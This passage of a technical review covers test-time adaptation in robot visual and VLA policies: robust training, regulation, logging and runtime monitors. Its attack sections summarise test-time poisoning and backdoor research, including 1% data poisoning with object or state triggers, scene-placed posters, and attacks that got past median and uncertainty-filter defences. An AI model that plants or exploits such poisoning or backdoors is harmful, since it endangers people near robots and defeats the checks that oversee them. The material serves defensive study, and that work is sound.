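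### Robust training and image repair for VLA models

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes VLA models in two stages. The first stage uses damaged instructions and then damaged images, with increasingly severe damage. The second returns to clean data, because training a model to ignore damage can also make it ignore details it needs.

They report gains of up to 16 percentage points, but the largest come from damaged instructions. For images alone, the average success rates (%) before and after the training were these:

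| Model | Kinds of image damage used in training | Kinds held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 47.0 → 51.3 | 68.6 → 68.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.8 → 95.0 | 95.6 → 95.0 |
| π0 | 84.7 → 91.0 | 91.4 → 92.0 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that robustness to unfamiliar image damage remains limited. Their test is weak evidence either way, because the damage held out of training was changing noise that barely affected the models to begin with. Before the training, OpenVLA scored 70.3% on clean images and less than two points lower with this noise, so the training had little to recover.

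The results are clearer for familiar kinds of image damage. π0's success rate on shifted images rose from 52.5% to 88.8%, and this increase accounts for almost half of its average gain. On a real arm, across two tasks and three kinds of image alteration, successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60. On one of those tasks, however, successes with clean images fell from eight to six out of ten.

After the first stage alone, OpenVLA scored 45.0% on familiar image damage, lower than before any of this training. The second stage raised the score to about the same level as ordinary training on a mixture of clean and damaged data, which reached 51.1%. In the original model, the gradients for clean and damaged images had a cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for clean and damaged instructions. This suggests that ordinary training did about as well on images because the conflict that the two stages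 are meant to avoid is mostly about language.

Another option is to repair the image and leave the policy frozen, as SCMA's converter does. BYOVLA, by Asher Hancock and colleagues (2025), edits irrelevant parts of the image that could distract the model. Xie and colleagues compared it with their own method and with RobustVLA, which fine-tunes on many kinds of damage. These are averages over colour changes, noise, rotation and shifting, in per cent:

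| Model | Original | BYOVLA | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.3 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| π0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 87.6 | 90.5 |

BYOVLA had little effect, but the comparison doesn't suit it because removing a distracting object from the background can't undo rotation or noise, which affect the whole picture. The training is also more specific than the averages suggest. On noisy images, OpenVLA scored 60.9% with RobustVLA and 1.0% with STRONG-VLA. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training.

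### Attributing a gain

Let P be the score of a plain policy, F that of the network with the self-supervised task but no updates, and A that of the same network with updates. Then

A − P = (F − P) + (A − F)

Only A − F, the adapted score minus the frozen score, measures the effect of adaptation. In the test with strong colours, plain SAC averaged 552, PAD's frozen network 592 and PAD 652. Of PAD's 100-point gain over plain SAC, 40 points came from training and 60 from updates during deployment. The part due to training should also be subtracted from VANE's headline gain.

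A large A − F can still have little practical value, as with rotation updates on out-of-focus images, where training on the rotation task had first damaged the frozen network. The updated policy must therefore also beat the best frozen alternative. In a fair test, both policies would have the same sensors, performance during adaptation would count, and any access to rewards would be reported.

The two approaches can be combined. Under a strong change of background, Yoneda and colleagues' feature alignment helped SVEA more than it helped a plain policy. Training Mantis on altered scenes improved it far more than T3VF's updates did, and also made those updates more useful. Alfarra and colleagues found that updates still helped a walking-robot policy trained with domain randomization, though they tested changes in terrain and mass, not appearance. Robust training may keep the features close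 enough to normal for the self-supervised loss to give useful gradients.

### Where updating helped and where it hurt

A robust policy works immediately and needs no extra computation on the robot, whereas an adapting policy needs experience in the new setting. At one move per second, the navigation agents' 166,000 moves of adaptation would take 46 hours. Longer episodes give updates more time to improve the policy, but also more time to make it worse.

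In the second and third columns of the table below, arrows go from the frozen network's score to the same network's score with updates, unless noted otherwise. In the last column, they go from the score with ordinary training to the score with robust training. Percentages are success rates, and other scores are returns.

| Shift or condition | Updates helped | Updates did little or hurt | Robust training, then frozen |
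|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | PAD, 592 → 652 | Rotation task on DMControl, 412 → 409 | SVEA, 889 |
| Video in part of the background | PAD, 610 → 660 | PAD on Cartpole balance, 691 → 687 | SVEA, 848 |
| Video everywhere | SCMA, but only with rewards did it beat SGQN | PAD, 123, close to plain policies | SGQN, 748 |
| Lighting | Rotation task in a maze, −84 → 312 | Action prediction in the same maze, 239 → −460 | Mantis, 62.5% → 67.8% |
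| Blur or fog | SALT, when it began during the task | SALT, when it was there from the start | Navigation out of focus, 75.9% → 81.3% |
| Spattered lens | Rotation task, 23.5% → 61.1% | Action prediction, 20.4% → 14.2% | 33.6% → 23.9% |
| Cracked lens | Neither task | Rotation task, 67.1% → 60.4% | 82.1% → 88.4% |
| Camera moved | MoVie on DMControl, 396 → 623 | MoVie on pushing, 46% → 48% | A VLA model fine-tuned on altered scenes, 55.6% → 92.8% |
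| Physics | PAD on pushing, all changes at once, 48% → 76% | PAD with the arm's mounting moved, 86% → 84% | No comparison with robust visual training |
| No change | No method clearly | Action prediction in navigation, 98.5% → 37.3% | SVEA on pushing, 76% → 72% |
| Long episodes or runs | PAD on Walker walk, ten times the length, 3,830 → 5,505 | One-step updates over 50,000 moves, worse on all six tasks | No drift in the weights |
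| Little time per action | No direct test | SALT, planning time 135 → 559 milliseconds when it updates | No added delay |
| Change resembles the training alterations | T3VF, 2.8 points | PAD, far behind SVEA on colours | Narrower view, 42.5% → 71.7% |
| Change unlike the training alterations | Rotation task with a spattered lens | T3VF, 0.5 points | SGQN with masked images, 276 |

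## Attacks on a policy that learns from what it sees

A misleading image can fool a frozen policy only while it is in the camera's view. If the policy is adapting, the image also changes the policy's weights, and those changes remain after the image is gone.

Suppose someone dims the cart's camera by half. A frozen cart overshoots to 8, but stops correctly at 4 again once the light returns. An adapting cart copes better with the dimming because its updates raise the encoder's gain from 1 towards 2. But if the light returns when the gain has reached 2, the cart stops short at 2. With a step size of 0.25, each further move in normal light halves the error in the gain. With the step size of 1 that worked for the dimmed camera, the gain would swing between 2 and 0 indefinitely.

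*Test-time poisoning* means feeding a model inputs that make it learn the wrong thing while it is in use. Experiments on it have mostly used image classifiers, and no published study appears to have tried it on a visual policy that adapts during deployment. Some attacks on VLA models instead poison the training data to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the trigger is an object in view, and poisoning 1% of the data is enough. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the robot's starting state.

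### What an attacker could reach

The scene is the easiest thing to tamper with. A visitor could leave a printed pattern beside the cube, play a video on a screen behind it, or switch off a lamp. A printed pattern has to work from changing distances and angles and fills only part of the picture, whereas someone who has broken into the camera's software can change every pixel. If several robots share their updates, poisoning one could affect the others. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) examines this threat for devices that share what they learn in use.

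Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the current weights, a *grey-box* attacker knows only some details, such as the weights before adaptation, and a *black-box* attacker sees only the outputs. Some attacks, such as switching off a lamp, require no knowledge of the policy. Grey-box attacks on VLA models are plausible because anyone can download the weights of OpenVLA and several others.

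How long an attack's effect lasts depends on the method. PAD and SALT return to their trained weights for each new episode, while TTT-VLA keeps its adapted prompt. Adaptation mainly helps an attacker whose access is brief, since one with permanent control of the camera could mislead a frozen policy permanently too.

### Malicious images in a shared batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) attacks methods that, like Tent, re-estimate the mean and spread of the network's features from each batch of images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch.

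Each batch held 200 corrupted photographs. The researchers picked one as the victim and chose a wrong label for it at random. They left the victim unaltered and adjusted the pixels of a few other images to make the network give it that label. On ImageNet-C, which has a thousand classes, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials across six adaptation methods. On the ten-class CIFAR-10-C, ten succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, and it took 40 to exceed 80%. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images could also raise Tent's overall error on the unaltered images from 45% to 75%.

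This was a white-box attack, and the attacker could also see every other image in the batch. It worked mainly by changing the batch statistics, which the network recalculates for the next batch, so most of the effect may not last. Wu, Jia and colleagues exclude methods that adapt to a single image, because those methods' predictions don't depend on other people's images.

A robot with its own camera is closer to that excluded case. The 32 images in a PAD update are crops from one move, and the transformers in most VLA models normalise each input separately. The attack would be more relevant to a server that processes images from many robots in shared batches.

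### Poison that stays in the weights

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four methods, including the online rotation method of Sun and colleagues, which PAD builds on. The rotation method processes one image at a time, and the network in these tests had no batch statistics to exploit, so the attack could only do damage by changing the weights.

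The attackers could not see the target's weights or outputs. They trained a substitute network on different photographs, then altered images so that the substitute misjudged their rotation at all four angles. No pixel changed by more than an eighth of its range. After the target adapted to 100 of these images, its accuracy on blurred photographs fell from about 64% to 27%. The same network without adaptation scored 62%.

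Another of the four methods, DUA, updates only the stored means and spreads of the features. Ten images with added random noise lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%. This attack needs no substitute network, and a faulty camera could do similar damage.

Unpoisoned images seen after an attack repaired much of the harm. When Cong and colleagues gave DUA 500 poisoned images followed by 500 unpoisoned ones, accuracy on blurred photographs was 66%, compared with 44% in the opposite order. They point out that even a temporary drop could cause an accident. Seeing unpoisoned images beforehand gave little protection. With the rotation method, 5,000 of them raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6.

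### Attacks under tighter limits

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies gave attackers too much power. Their attacker knows the original weights but not the adapted ones, and can't see other users' images. The attack has to work while unpoisoned images are also arriving, and the attacker learns about the current network only from its outputs for the poisoned images.

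The table shows percentage error rates without an attack and then under the most damaging attack tested, with poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream. SAR skips uncertain images, CoTTA learns from averaged weights, and ROID mixes its weights with the original ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C (10 classes) | CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | ImageNet-C (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
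| Tent | 19.7 → 73.9 | 60.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 → 26.8 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 → 18.3 | 32.1 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 32.3 | 53.4 → 59.9 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than people had believed. This holds for CoTTA and ROID, which still beat the frozen network on all three benchmarks while under attack, but not for Tent, which did much worse than the frozen network on two of them. CoTTA's result doesn't guarantee long-term safety, since the method collapsed on Press and colleagues' long streams with no attacker present.

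An attacker may not need to alter any images. In Hoang, Vo and Do's *R.I.P* (2024), the attacker submits ordinary labelled photographs of one class, notes which ones the network misclassifies, and submits those again. Many adaptation methods train on the network's own predictions, so each repetition reinforces the mistake. Over 500 batches of this attack on CIFAR-100-C, the seven methods tested had average error rates between 42% and 57%, compared with 39% for the frozen network. One of them, CoTTA, was already worse than the frozen network before the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, all seven still had lower error rates than the frozen network under attack.

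The attacker's inputs have to stay in the stream for a long time, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On a robot, this is easier than it sounds, because an object that the policy misreads could sit on the table all afternoon. Someone could also leave such an object there by accident.

An attack can also be selective. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, made networks give a chosen label only to images carrying a trigger, while keeping the overall mix of predicted labels close to normal. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 79% to 93% of marked images in CIFAR-10-C, compared with about 3% without it. They suggest that an attacker could stick such a patch on a real object. But the attacker's other images must be in the same batch as the marked one, so this attack also suits a shared server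 better than a robot with its own camera.

### What carries over to a robot

A robot that learns from a single stream of images avoids attacks that depend on other people's images, but it is more vulnerable to persistent ones. A poster behind the cube appears in frame after frame, with no unpoisoned images to dilute its effect. Dilution helped the classifiers considerably. When half of 100 images were poisoned, the rotation method scored 88.5% on clean photographs, compared with 93.4% when none were.

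Recovery may also be harder, because a poisoned policy can steer the arm away from the situations whose images would correct it.

Updating only a few parameters gives weak protection against attacks. Cong and colleagues found the rotation method the easiest to attack of the four they tested, which they attribute to the method updating the whole feature extractor. But Tent and DUA each update less than 1% of the parameters, and attacks still did serious harm to both. SALT restricts updates more firmly by limiting its multipliers, although nobody has tested whether an attacker could do harm within that limit.

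The most important difference is the source of the training target, which is the command the robot sent in PAD and the reading from the robot's own sensors in TTT-VLA. An attacker who can only change the scene can't falsify either one directly. This should block the attack with repeated mistakes in its original form, because the network isn't training on its own guesses. But correct targets aren't a complete defense, since the cart's recorded actions were correct throughout the dimming and the updates still left it with the wrong gain.

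Methods that predict future images are more exposed, because a screen in the camera's view affects both the input and the target. SALT's target is the policy's own earlier plan, so a misleading image at one replan can produce a wrong target for the next. An estimated reward may be the most attractive thing to attack. For example, leaving a photograph of the finished task on the table might cause TT-VLA's progress estimator to score the task as complete.

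### Defences and what they cost

One defence replaces the mean in the batch statistics with the median. A single extreme value can move a mean any distance, but attackers must control at least half of the values to do that to a median. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this defence against white-box attackers who controlled 20% of each batch on CIFAR-10-C and 10% on ImageNet-C.

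| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median instead of mean | Success against Tent fell from 72.4% to 18.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 91.5% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C | Error rose by 0.3 and 2.9 points in a method that only re-estimates the statistics |
| 60% training-time statistics, with a network trained on adversarial images | Success fell to about 20% with 20 malicious images in 200 | Little loss of accuracy up to 60%, more beyond it |
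| Adversarial training of the rotation method | Poisoned images no longer lowered accuracy | About 13 times the training time, and lower accuracy |
| Skipping uncertain images | Error under two attacks fell from 73.9% to 35.9% and from 54.1% to 46.2% | No separate figure |
| The same, plus randomly altered copies and averaged weights | Error under the same attacks fell to 19.8% and 20.2% | Probably small, since CoTTA uses the last two and made fewer errors than Tent |

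The second row comes from Wu, Jia and colleagues, the third from Cong and colleagues, and the last two from Su and colleagues. Compressing the images, reducing their colour depth, and randomly resizing them did not stop the attack on the rotation method.

Later attacks got past several of these defences. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious images produced more confident predictions than benign images did, so a filter for uncertain images didn't catch them. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median defence. Averaging weights cut the success rate to about 13%, but it rose back to 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images.

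A defence against one attack can also strengthen another. Training on randomly altered copies helped greatly against Su and colleagues' attacks, but it is also why repeated mistakes are so damaging, because it turns one misread image into many with the same wrong label. Hoang and colleagues found that stronger alterations made the attack more damaging.

The median would do little to protect PAD's arm, because a poster behind the cube can appear in most or all of the 32 crops. Adversarial training doesn't need many independent images, but training a VLA model for 13 times as long would take a very large amount of compute.

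The safeguards against accidental damage can also fail against an attacker. A reset limits how long poisoning lasts, but the attacker can poison the policy again afterwards. SALT's gate opens when the image features change suddenly, so briefly covering the lens could open it for the rest of the task. Even if the resulting updates did no other harm, they would slow the arm, which has to wait for each one. VANE tests each candidate on the next four prediction pairs, all of which could show the same misleading screen.

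A visitor can't change images stored before deployment, so testing updates on them would be harder to manipulate. But a strict test would also reject useful repairs. For the cart in dim light, a gain of 2 is exactly right, yet it would fail on every stored image.

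## Testing, approving and monitoring a system that changes after release

Testing the pushing arm before sale shows the manufacturer how one set of weights behaves. If the policy is frozen, the results still apply on the customer's table, at least in scenes like those in the test. An adapting policy changes its weights with the first update. At 20 updates a second, it changes them 576,000 times in an eight-hour shift, and the manufacturer has tested only the original weights.

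The count overstates the problem because most of these versions barely differ from the one before, but small changes add up. Bodnar and colleagues' continually updated policies ended up worse than unadapted ones after 50,000 moves, and this robot would make 50,000 updates in 42 minutes.

### Testing the update rule together with the policy

In an adapting system, the weights θ change from step to step along with the arm and the cube:

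θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

The update rule U includes the loss, the step size, any gate and any reset. Testing U means running the released weights with updates switched on, in scenes that change the way a customer's might, and scoring what the robot does. A good score for the weights alone is weak evidence that U is safe to run. In CRLMaze, for example, inverse-dynamics updates ruined a good policy in the same maze it was trained in.

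Resetting the robot to its trained weights before every episode, as PAD and SALT do, makes testing manageable because each episode is then a new trial of the same system, even if the weights change many times within it. A tester who sees no collisions in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 3/n. For a bound of one in a thousand, the tester would need 3,000 episodes without a collision, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

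Without resets between episodes, each episode depends on what the robot has seen since its weights were last restored. If the weights are restored once a day, each independent trial is a whole eight-hour shift, so 3,000 trials take 24,000 hours. If they are never restored, each robot provides only one independent trial, which lasts its entire working life.

A test result holds only for the kinds of scene in the test, but the main appeal of adaptation is that it can handle changes nobody foresaw.

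Bounds on the parameters also help. SALT's multipliers, for example, can move only within a narrow range, so testers could search that range for bad combinations before release, though they couldn't try every one. CGPI's limit on the navigation policy's scores gives a guarantee without any search. Suppose the frozen policy chooses a dangerous staircase with probability 0.001. The updates can multiply the odds by at most e^(2α), which is 2.7 if α is 0.5, so the probability stays below 0.003. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the updates could still bring the robot to the staircase more often.

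### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, doesn't forbid learning after release. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that may adapt once deployed (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The demanding rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, and pass it again after a *substantial modification*.

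Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under the wording before the 2026 amendments, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the assessment must also have covered the change.

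No provider can list 576,000 sets of weights in advance, because they depend on images the robot hasn't seen yet. The workable reading is that the provider fixes the update rule and limits its effects. But the exception refers to changes in the system's performance as well as in the system itself, so SALT's limits on its multipliers probably wouldn't be enough. The provider would also have to show how well the arm works anywhere within those limits. It is unclear how much evidence would satisfy an assessor. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies writing about general-purpose models complains that the Act describes substantial modification only vaguely.

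Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loop. A robot arm that misses a cube and then trains on images of the bare table is in such a loop if "biased" covers systematic movement errors as well as unfair treatment of people, but the Act doesn't define the word. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with Article 15's rules on robustness and cybersecurity more generally.

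So the Act would allow unsupervised updates in the field for a high-risk system if the provider had planned them, included them in the assessment and controlled the feedback. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

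The Omnibus also removed machinery, including most industrial robots, from the direct scope of Articles 15 and 43. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements have to reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, so they should include some form of the feedback rule. Article 43(4) isn't on the list of articles to carry over.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

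The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Unlike the AI Act, it requires manufacturers to design the control system so that the machine can't change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. A robot whose learning could create a hazard therefore violates the regulation when it is sold, even if the hazard never occurs.

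Machines with *self-evolving* behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the behaviour changes the manufacturer intends.

PAD's updates could meet these conditions if nothing the policy learned could make the arm dangerous. The easiest way to show that would be to add a separate, fixed controller that limits the arm's speed, force and reach, whatever the policy commands. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the controller is safe, instead of proving it for 576,000 policies.

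The rules are stricter if the learning part itself performs a *safety function*, a protective function whose failure could increase a risk, such as stopping the arm when a network sees a hand. A third party must then carry out the assessment. The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) give such systems' opacity and dependence on data as the reasons, and they exempt software that can't learn or evolve. The regulation doesn't outright ban updating the hand detector in the field, but the manufacturer would have to convince an outside assessor that no update could make it miss a hand. None of the methods described so far provides such evidence.

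It is also unclear which systems count as self-evolving. The testing company Intertek's interpretation, in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, is that even a pretrained model may qualify if it behaves adaptively in operation. If that is right, freezing the hand detector might not avoid the third-party assessment. Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the Commission's guide had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions as of 11 November 2026. The published chapter on control systems covers outside interference and logs, but not the clause on changes a machine makes to itself.

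An owner who switched on adaptation in a robot sold with a frozen policy would be making a change the manufacturer hadn't planned. If the change created a hazard that required new guards and changes to the safety controls, the owner would have to arrange a new conformity assessment.

### Medicine and aviation

Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under this guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission.

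The FDA's guidance allows for automatic software changes and for changes that differ between sites, so it doesn't rule out adaptation in the field. But each change has to pass tests with criteria set in advance. PAD would fail that condition because it acts on every update immediately. VANE comes closer because it tries each update on a copy first, but it checks prediction error, and the FDA would want evidence of how well the device performs its medical task. Testing against a stored set of labelled cases could supply some of that evidence, but it might also reject useful repairs, as with the cart in dim light.

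Aviation leaves the least room for systems that change after release. In Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will initially accept unsupervised learning only in components at assurance level D or its equivalents. Level D, the second lowest of five, covers functions whose failure would have minor effects. Self-supervised updates use no labels, so they would presumably fall under this limit. The guidance also relies on evidence from development that a trained model will work on new data, and that evidence applies less to a model each time it retrains in flight. Unsupervised updates to anything critical therefore look unapprovable for now, and even at level D an applicant would have to find a way to show that the updated model still met its requirements.

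Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. Under the Omnibus, future aviation rules for AI safety components must take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including the feedback rule.

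### Logs and restorable versions

After an accident, investigators need to know which version of the policy was in control. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to record modifications to their software. Self-evolving machines must also allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for a year. The regulation also requires a log, going back five years, of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. It doesn't make clear whether weights that the robot computes for itself count as an upload.

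Saving every version is practical only if each update changes only a few numbers. The table assumes four bytes per number and the same 576,000 updates per shift, far more than SALT or VANE would make.

| What the updates change | Numbers | One version | Every version in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT's multipliers on SmolVLA | 2,560 | 10 kilobytes | 5.9 gigabytes |
| SALT's multipliers on GR00T | 24,576 | 98 kilobytes | 57 gigabytes |
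| VANE's prompt bank | 131,072 | 524 kilobytes | 302 gigabytes |
| A whole seven-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 28 gigabytes | 16 petabytes |

The alternative is to save what went into the updates and recompute the weights later. For PAD, 576,000 uncompressed images come to about 17 gigabytes. The log would also have to include the actions, the starting weights, and the random numbers used for cropping. Different hardware can round numbers differently, so over thousands of updates the recomputed policy may still drift from the deployed one. Saving the full weights every few minutes would keep the drift small.

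A saved version is useful only if operators have a rule for when to restore it. Restoring the latest one may not help, because the damage could have started hours before it was saved. Operators should therefore keep several versions, always including the released one. The robot should stop before switching policies, because a sudden change in mid-push could jerk the arm. Adaptation should then stay off until someone has found the cause. Otherwise the same tablecloth, or the same poster left by an attacker, could damage the weights in the same way again.

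### Monitors and limits on where the robot adapts

The self-supervised loss does not reliably detect failure, because it can be near zero even when the arm is stuck at the end of its range. A person can watch whether the arm completes its task, but this is slow. Suppose the arm normally fails 10% of its attempts, and an inspector watches 50 attempts and raises an alarm if ten or more fail. If the failure rate were still 10%, the inspector would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. If it had doubled to 20%, the inspector would catch the change only 56% of the time. At 30 seconds per attempt, the robot would make 30,000 more updates during the inspection.

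A runtime monitor reacts much faster, but it should be independent of the policy. If it used the policy's encoder, each update would change the monitor as well. If it had its own network but shared the camera, the same glare could disrupt both. A fixed program that reads joint positions and motor currents avoids both problems and can stop the arm at a boundary or above a force limit. The boundary needs a margin because the monitor might take a fifth of a second to respond, and an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel ten centimetres in that time, before it starts to brake. Such a monitor also can't detect that the arm is pushing the wrong object if the arm stays within the boundary and the force limit.

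Operators can also restrict where adaptation runs. A warehouse might allow a limited number of updates at night in a fenced cell, and have staff test the resulting policy before the robot works near people in the morning. The weights would then stay frozen during the day, so the robot would run the same policy that staff had tested. However, it couldn't adapt to the evening sun until the following night.

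The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. According to the recital on this duty, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. The Omnibus dropped a planned mandatory template for monitoring plans, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

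### Whether safety behaviour survives the updates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a visual policy keeps its learned safety behaviour, such as slowing down near a hand or refusing an instruction to throw a knife, after deployment-time updates. The benchmarks mostly count completed tasks, so an arm that passes a centimetre from someone's fingers scores the same as one that waits.

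There is reason to expect the robot to become less reliable at slowing down near hands. If nobody reaches across the table for a week, none of that week's updates will include an image that calls for slowing down, and PAD's loss wouldn't rise if the encoder stopped representing hands. The control head would still contain the rule "slow down near a hand" but might no longer receive the features that trigger it.

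Research on language models shows that safety behaviour can erode as a side effect of training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data weakened their refusals of harmful requests. This was ordinary training with supplied answers, so it doesn't show how fast a robot would lose its safety behaviour. The evidence from robots is more encouraging but indirect. Alfarra and colleagues' simulated walking robots kept their old skill on flat ground, but the researchers did not test the robots' behaviour around people.

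The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could move a dummy hand into the arm's path at random moments and record the closest distance and the contact force, first with the released weights and again after 1,000 and 50,000 updates made with no hand in view. They should also test a frozen copy of the policy with the same hand movements and lighting, because a change in the light could make the system fail to detect the hand even without any updates.
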